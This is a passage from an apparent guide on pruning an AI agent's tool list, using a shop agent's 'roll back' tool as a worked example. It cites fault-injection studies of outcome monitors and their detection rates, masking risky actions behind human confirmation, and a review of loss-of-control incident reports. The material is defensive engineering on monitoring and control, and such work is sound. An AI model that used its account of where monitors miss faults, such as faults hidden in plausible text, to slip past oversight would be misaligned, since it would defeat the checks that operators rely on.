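Before accepting that result, the team should test whether the agent chooses the action when it is needed, whether the action then works, and whether the agent avoids it otherwise. *RL-STPA* (2026) shows how a hazard table can supply the test cases. For a drone trained by reinforcement learning, it lists failing to avoid an obstacle, avoiding one that isn't there, reacting too late, and reacting too weakly or too strongly. The equivalents for roll back are leaving wrong prices in place, undoing a correct update, acting after customers have already placed orders, and restoring too few or too many prices.

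An agent may fail to use a tool it has. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) injected faults that produced false but plausible results, such as a negative price. A separate program checked for impossible or inconsistent values, warned the agent, and named other tools it could try. Across four models, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. In a later experiment, a warning without the list of tools brought no improvement, but restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. The agents could call these tools in every version, so the gain came from reminding them of the tools at the right moment.

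The same reminders can mislead an agent when nothing is wrong. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it, but five tasks in each total were completed only in that condition. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculate that, under pessimistic assumptions, the reminders would be a net benefit only if about a third of tasks contained a fault. A team that tests its recovery tools only in emergencies would not notice the harm they do in ordinary work.

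In the shop, the description of roll back says only that it "reverts a change". The team adds that the agent should use it when prices look wrong after a bulk update. Similarly, telling agents when to quit helped them more than just permitting them to quit. The agent now rolls back in 90 percent of the forced failures. With all its tools, its average loss falls to $190, so removing roll back would cost 8.1 cents per session instead of 3.6.

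The team also checks that roll back works while the price-checking program is down and that it restores all 3,000 prices. In 20,000 ordinary sessions, the agent makes 10 needless rollbacks, each of which causes $20 of extra work. These add 1 cent per session to the 4 cents for having the tool on the list. Keeping roll back therefore costs 5 cents per session and prevents a loss of 8.1 cents. Deletion had looked better in the earlier removal test only because the agent used the tool badly.

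Next, the team tries demoting roll back by hiding it behind a tool search. The agent finds it in only 20 percent of the forced failures, and the average loss rises to $820. That adds 6.3 cents per session, but hiding the tool could save at most 5 cents.

### From test results to a decision

With these results, the team can consider four options in order:

1. Delete the action if another one that will stay does the same job in every failure on the hazard list, and removal tests show no meaningful loss, including tests of groups.
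2. Mask it by condition if misuse would do more harm than a delay, and a reliable rule can identify when the agent should have it. The agent must be able to meet the condition during the failure itself.
3. Demote it if the agent can afford the extra step and reliably finds the action in forced-need tests.
4. Otherwise, keep it always visible.

If the evidence is too weak to choose between these options, the action stays visible until better tests are available. A team may also decide in advance to keep an action that could prevent certain severe losses, even when removing it gives better results on average.

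| Tool | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Second search tool | Delete | Same program as the main search |
| Delete listings | Mask until a person confirms | Mistakes cost 20 cents per session, delays only 3 |
| Sales report | Demote | Never urgent, and the agent finds it when asked for a report |
| Ask a person | Keep visible | No substitute when instructions conflict |
| Roll back | Keep visible | Prevents more loss than it causes |

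The figures for deleting listings assume one mistaken deletion per 10,000 sessions at $2,000 each, and three delayed deletions per 1,000 sessions at $10 each. Doshi and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme for masks of this kind, in which the system always forbids some uses of a tool, requires others, allows some without confirmation, and asks for the user's approval for the rest. Required uses are helpful for safety because a system could make the agent notify someone after a rollback instead of merely allowing the agent to do so.

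The three changes shorten the agent's visible list from 12 tools to 9, and usage figures alone would not have justified any of them. The team then repeats the forced failures with the final list, because changes that were harmless separately may cause problems together.

Researchers have tested some of these steps together. Uesato and colleagues combined a search for failures with an estimate of how often they occur. Panthi and Abdelfattah combined injected faults, runs with and without information about recovery tools, and checks on ordinary tasks. Doshi and colleagues went from hazard analysis to enforceable rules, but tested the rules only in a formal model of their calendar agent. A program found no remaining violations in the sequences it searched. The combination of all five steps and the decision rule is new, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A fair trial would apply this procedure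 and simple usage-based pruning to the same agents, then compare the results on failures written by people who worked on neither method.

### Failures that nobody foresees

The main objection is that the procedure starts from a list of failures, and people can't list failures they haven't imagined. Panthi and Abdelfattah measured a version of this problem by having someone write faults based on real incidents without seeing which checks their monitor used. The monitor detected about 46 percent of these faults. On one model, it caught 83 percent of those that broke a rule about structured values, such as a price that must be positive, but only 22 percent of those hidden in plausible text.

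A team can use the same approach to test its hazard list. If outsiders name 40 possible failures and the list covers only 25 of them, the list is incomplete, and the team should be slower to delete any action. Good coverage would be less conclusive, because insiders and outsiders may overlook the same dangers.

A team can keep a few general-purpose fallbacks, such as stopping, undoing the last change and asking a person. These can help with many failures that nobody has described, so the team shouldn't remove them merely because every failure on its list has a specific remedy. But a person may not answer in time, some changes can't be undone, and stopping halfway through a task can do damage. The agent may also never choose these fallbacks unless it practices them in training and the team regularly tests whether it uses them.

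It also helps to make removal reversible, for instance by hiding a tool for a trial period before deleting its code. Restoring the tool comes too late for the first emergency in which it is needed, so trial removals are better suited to tools whose absence would cause delay or extra work than to tools that prevent serious or irreversible harm.

After deployment, the team can look for signs that an option is missing. The agent may try to call a tool that doesn't exist, search for a suitable tool and find none, or use a long workaround. People also need to read some of the agent's work, because an agent that fails without noticing leaves no such signs. Panthi and Abdelfattah cite one production system in which people reading the output were the first to notice 70 percent of the silent failures.

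*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 22 incident reports and found only one that recorded whether the agent had a way to stop, which it did because the abort command had failed. In the other cases, a reader can't tell whether the agent lacked the option or didn't use it. An agent that lacked the option needs a new tool, while one that didn't use it needs better training or instructions, so each report should list the tools the agent could see at the time.
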